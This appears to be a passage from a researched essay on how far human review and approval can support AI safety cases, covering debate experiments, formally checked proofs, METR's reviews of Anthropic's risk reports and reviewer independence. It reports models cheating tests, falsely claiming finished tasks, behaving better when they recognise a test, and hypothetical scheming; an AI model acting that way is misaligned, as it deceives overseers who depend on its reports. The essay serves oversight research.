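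Consultancy is also easy to beat. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Someone who always believes a chatbot that is right nine times in ten would score 90%, more than the human judges achieved in any of these debate experiments. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because their consultant argued for assigned answers.

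Debate also depends on true arguments having an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that in conversations with AI models, arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence in their initial answers. False arguments were less persuasive to people who were confident in the truth, but those people least need help. Although the experiments tested conversations rather than debates, they suggest that an inexperienced judge won't recognise the true argument by how convincing it sounds, so the opposing debater has to expose the false one.

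Experiments with AI judges can't establish how well people would do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker model score a stronger one's answers during training. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

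### Answers that need little judgment

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for an answer that is easy to check. A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture shows how well this can work. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *y*² from the first number. The conjecture said that whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map can undo the original.

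According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Fable 5. The counterexample is a single map in three variables. To check it, a person confirms that its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a short piece of code. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

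Someone who has no idea how to find such a map can still check it, just as they could check a finished Sudoku. They don't have to trust Fable, follow its reasoning or be a good judge of mathematical arguments, and the determinant is the same however confidently Fable words its answer.

Few questions have such short answers. A proof that something is impossible can be very long, and a reader may miss a faulty step. Proof-checking programs such as Lean and Isabelle test whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules, so people can accept a proof that passes without reading all of it. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both came with versions for Lean.

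Raters still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they mean. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can calculate a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. If the Lean file defined "method" too narrowly, Lean could correctly accept a proof of a much weaker theorem. A definition that nothing satisfies is worse, because any claim about all such things is then true. Checking the definitions takes expertise, but there is far less to check than in the whole proof.

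Some of this work can also be formal. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified Alpöge's map independently in Isabelle. They calculate the determinant of the Jacobian matrix and prove that its entries are the right ones for the map, so nobody has to trust that they copied the entries correctly. A person must still confirm that the definition of a polynomial inverse in their file matches the one in the conjecture.

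Even a correct proof of the right statement can leave the most important practical questions open. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that a Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026). The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. Governments and companies needed to know whether their encryption was still safe, but they could not learn this from the theorem.

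The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Other cryptographers can check whether the algorithm applies to a particular standard. How much the attack will improve is a forecast, and the advice weighs that risk against the risk of keeping older encryption. Neither the forecast nor the advice can be checked with the proof assistant Lean or against an answer key.

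Safety research involves many questions of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most oversight methods split a hard task into smaller ones and assume that one person can judge each of them correctly. Some of the smaller tasks still require judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a newer model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about that no matter how carefully they read the experiment. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

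## What human approval can support in a safety case

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe even when no proof or answer key can settle the question. They often ask qualified people to examine the evidence and say whether they find it sound. To get from "qualified people found this sound" to "this is sound", a safety case needs four premises:

1. The reviewers know enough to recognise the errors that matter.
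2. They reach their verdicts independently, both of one another and of the developer.
3. They have seen enough of the evidence.
4. Their error rate, if anyone has measured it, still holds for the current model's work.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion is only probable, because good reviewers with full access still approve some bad work. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives that probability.

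### The arithmetic of approval

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct before anyone reviews them, *h* the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

P(correct, given approval) = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, reviewers' false positive rate was 29.6% before the model's preference training and 47.9% after it. If we assume that half of all outputs are correct and that reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones, one approval raises confidence in an output from 50% to 73% before training (0.40 / 0.548), but only to 63% after it (0.40 / 0.6395). A developer who measured the false positive rate before training and kept using it afterward would overstate confidence in an approved output by about ten percentage points.

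Training could make up for this if it also raised the share of correct outputs from 50% to about 62%, since an approved output would then again be 73% likely to be correct. The probability before review matters a great deal. At the later false positive rate, one approval raises a claim that was 10% likely to be true to only 16%, and a claim that was 90% likely to 94%. Programmers can estimate this starting probability by running thorough tests on a sample of programs. But nobody has a large set of claims like "this model would not sabotage our research" and a count of how many are true, so the starting probability for such a claim is a matter of judgment.

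At the later rate, each independent approval multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 0.80 / 0.479, or 1.67. Five of them multiply the odds by 13, which gives 93%. If the five reviewers always reach the same verdict, the last four add nothing and confidence stays at 63%. Real panels fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that the five share a single verdict in some cases and judge independently in the rest:

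| Cases in which all five share one verdict | Confidence after five approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 69% |
| All | 63% |

Even a small chance that reviewers share a verdict makes unanimous approval much weaker evidence, because five independent reviewers would all approve a wrong output only 2.5% of the time (0.479⁵), compared with 47.9% for reviewers who share a verdict. Adding reviewers can weaken the evidence further. With a 10% chance of a shared verdict, an output that ten reviewers unanimously approve has a 78% chance of being correct, which is lower than with five. Ten independent reviewers would all approve a correct output only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so unanimous approval from ten is a sign that they were not judging independently.

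### A survey of sixteen employees

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do the work of its junior researchers, the threshold for stricter safeguards. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, described in the model's *System Card* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

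METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic was using the answers to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low", but sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

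Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count after the follow-up was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who did not say. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

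The follow-up could still only lower the assessed risk, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Anthropic would not have found out if anyone had misread the question and given an answer that was too low. The survey's wording may also have biased answers toward lower risk. Its title named the safety level at issue, its opening said that the answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

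Anthropic's employees knew what a junior researcher does, but the question also required them to predict what a new model could do with better tools, and some may have spent little time with it. METR doubted that people answer such questions accurately, partly because of its own experiments. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

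The safety claim was also broader than anything the employees had assessed. Anthropic concluded there was very little risk from the model automating research in any field, using AI research as an early indicator for fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it and said it lacked the expertise to examine the question in depth. It also pointed out that a model could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, AI development could speed up enormously even with people choosing the direction.

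METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the safety level at which Anthropic released the model but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but the survey was weak evidence for it, because employees could have given the same answers about a considerably more capable model.

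### What METR approved in October

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July 2026, divides the argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into several claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the overall risk "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

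In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

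METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's safety case but doubted much of the argument, so counting its review as one more approval would be a misreading. If a model is safe because it can't carry out a harmful plan without being caught, a more capable successor may not be safe. Good evidence about safeguards or alignment training would be more likely to apply to the successor too, but METR found that evidence weak.

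Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they would usually have had no way to notice if Anthropic had overlooked something or described it wrongly. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

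A reviewer can read every test result and still miss a problem if the tests are misleading. In an earlier review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment tests would detect a problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

By November, METR had seen much more evidence than in October, this time about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,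 saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take more of METR's assessment on trust than they had in October.

Even with more access, METR still had unresolved questions. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Enough information to answer a question like this may not exist yet. If so, a reviewer's approval should include a wide range of uncertainty, however much the developer has shared.

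### Whether the reviewers are independent

Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's spring and October reviews but did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But if a developer can block bad reviews, the public may see only the good ones. One safeguard is to make it public that a review is under way, so that people would notice if it never appeared. In the spring, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report.

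According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such arrangements to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

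SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank regulators because regulators have legal authority over banks, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

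These ties don't show that any of METR's conclusions is wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's surveys, monitoring and reasoning, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. But its reviews of the February and August reports all agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating. Anthropic may be rating its risks about right, or METR may be reluctant to dispute the most important conclusion. Outsiders could tell which only by seeing how METR responds to a safety case known to be wrong.

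A reviewer with no ties to a developer can also share the developer's mistakes. If two organisations read the same report, use the same tests and accept the same theory of how models behave, a fault in any of these can mislead both. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors in reasoning, but if training left Claude with a blind spot about its own behaviour, the review is likely to have the same blind spot.

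Rules for evaluators deal more with ties and qualifications than with shared mistakes. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, requires assessors to be more independent when a system's failure would do more harm. A separate person may be enough when the harm would be small, but a separate organisation must assess the most critical systems.

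The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets conditions for evaluating the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to using evaluation teams with expertise in both AI and the risk in question, and to giving those teams adequate time, information and access. The code treats a doctorate or three years of relevant work as indications of expertise. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

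These conditions make it more likely that reviewers are competent and well informed. But the calculation requires the share of wrong safety arguments that a reviewer would approve, and that share can't be inferred from a doctorate.

### Errors that survive review

The problem may get harder as AI takes over more safety research, because reviewers will then be judging evidence that models produced. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that developers could come to trust a dangerous model in this way, even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Their argument has five steps:

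1. Developers need a realistic estimate of the probability that their next model is scheming.
2. To produce one, somebody has to carry out tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers do not notice, and these will be harder to spot in work by AI than in work by people.
4. Even if every single result is correct, people may combine the results wrongly, because the uncertainties behind them are connected.
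5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned model causing harm.

The second step is partly true by definition. Bowkis and colleagues define a class of tasks as those that people judge badly, so reviewers will miss errors on them. Evidence is still needed to show how much of a safety case depends on such tasks. The best example Bowkis and colleagues give is deciding what a test shows. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can usually measure what they care about directly, but those studying whether it would betray its developers can't put it in a position to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

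Safety cases clearly contain judgments of this kind. Anthropic's staff survey is one example, which the paper cites as an early way of assembling a safety assessment. It is much less clear how often experts get these judgments wrong. The paper cites the nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. This shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but it doesn't give an error rate for people judging AI safety today.

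For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues rely partly on the kind of training pressure that made mistakes harder to catch in Wen and colleagues' programming task. All research that passes review, including research by people, has been selected for approval to some degree. Training strengthens this selection by repeating it many times and changing the model doing the research each time. The pressure should be weaker for a model trained mainly on problems that a program can check.

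AI models doing research may also make mistakes that no human would. The paper imagines a model that designs a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers can learn to check file names after seeing this happen, but models pick up on subtler clues that people would not think to look for. However, if people and AI models make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's errors, which is how Jain and colleagues got slightly better results from combining them than from either alone.

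Current models sometimes misreport their work. The paper notes that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Researchers caught this behaviour, so the figures are better evidence that models produce misleading work than that reviewers can't detect it.

The fourth step may be the most important for safety cases. Suppose ten papers each test whether a model is scheming. Each has a 90% chance of giving a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming, and before the tests both possibilities seemed equally likely. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would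 make them reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 12%, and further papers resting on the same assumption would not lower it.

A reviewer could correctly approve each of the ten papers and still end up thousands of times too confident. Reading only the few most important papers makes the findings easier to combine, but the reviewer then has to trust whoever chose them, which may be the same AI that wrote them. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, but these can only include dependencies that somebody has noticed.

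The last step is strongest for failures that arrive suddenly and can't be undone. Many other failures first appear in a milder form. Users and OpenAI recognised the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The paper acknowledges that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because they tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or behave in obviously deceptive ways, but it expresses doubt that this will remain true of models more capable than people. If misalignment does become harder to catch, experience with today's models will give developers too much confidence in their methods.

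### Replies to the argument

One reply is that reviewers may not need to judge the hardest work, because models trained on many tasks with checkable answers could learn good judgment in general. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite a 2026 interview with Amodei for this view, answer that the usual examples of this, such as good writing, are tasks on which people can recognise success, so human ratings could have taught the skill directly. They add that nobody can confirm a model's skill has carried over to a task if nobody can mark its work on that task. A safety case therefore couldn't claim that the skill had carried over, even if it had.

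Another reply is to improve the reviewing. Developers could choose and train reviewers more carefully, or require AI researchers to point out the decisions their results depend on. They could also use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The paper predicts that these measures will fall short because human judgment is limited, but it does not estimate by how much. Trials of aids for raters have produced gains on some tasks and none on others, so it seems too early to say whether these measures will fall short.

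The argument also describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is. People doing safety research without AI also make mistakes, choose convenient methods and share assumptions with their colleagues. A developer deciding whether to use AI for this research needs to know how its undetected errors compare with those of human researchers. The paper gives reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI, but no measurements. It does establish that reviewers' approval of every piece of evidence in a safety case is not enough to show that the case as a whole is sound.

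### Measuring reviewers before relying on them

Developers could estimate their reviewers' false positive rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the rate is probably below 5%, because reviewers who miss 5% of errors would catch all 60 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Under the same assumptions as before, one approval at a false positive rate of 5% would raise confidence from 50% to 94%, slightly more than five independent approvals would at a rate of 47.9%. To support a rate below 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted errors without missing any.

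Few reviewers are likely to do that well, given that the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study failed to flag 56% of the planted errors. A poor result would still be useful, because it would show how much weight a safety case should give the approvals. The test would also have to mix sound work with the faulty work, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The planted errors need to resemble the ones that matter, because a mistake that a colleague inserts in an afternoon may be much easier to find than one that has survived a model's training. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team gets an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If developers used the current model for this, they would also learn whether an error rate measured on an earlier model still held.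 They would have to repeat the exercise for later models, and occasionally for the same reviewers, since people change with practice.

It also helps to ask reviewers about smaller claims. In its spring review, METR gave separate verdicts on several of Anthropic's claims, rating the quality of the reasoning and, where relevant, the adequacy of the information. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the overall risk was very low. But it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to support a low risk rating, a doubt that a single overall verdict would have hidden.

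Smaller claims are easier to judge, but a long argument needs nearly all of them to be right. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and reviewers' approval makes each one 95% likely to be correct, the whole argument is only about 60% likely to hold (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Developers can raise these figures by using a program to check steps such as proofs and calculations, which leaves people more time to check the rest, including whether the tests measure the right thing.

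Developers can also use planted errors to measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap. If two reviewers each miss 40 of 100 planted errors and their mistakes are independent, about 16 errors should get past both. If 35 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only 5 of the 40 that the first missed. The second approval then adds little to the first, and a developer would gain more from a reviewer with a different background or method than from a third of the same kind.

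This method can't find a blind spot that the people planting the errors share with the reviewers, because nobody would think to plant errors of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using studies whose results came out after a model's training data ends, which would partly avoid this problem. Reviewers who haven't heard the results could judge the model's reasoning about such a study, and researchers could then compare their verdicts with what happened. Nobody would have to think of the errors in advance, but the test covers only questions that have since been answered.
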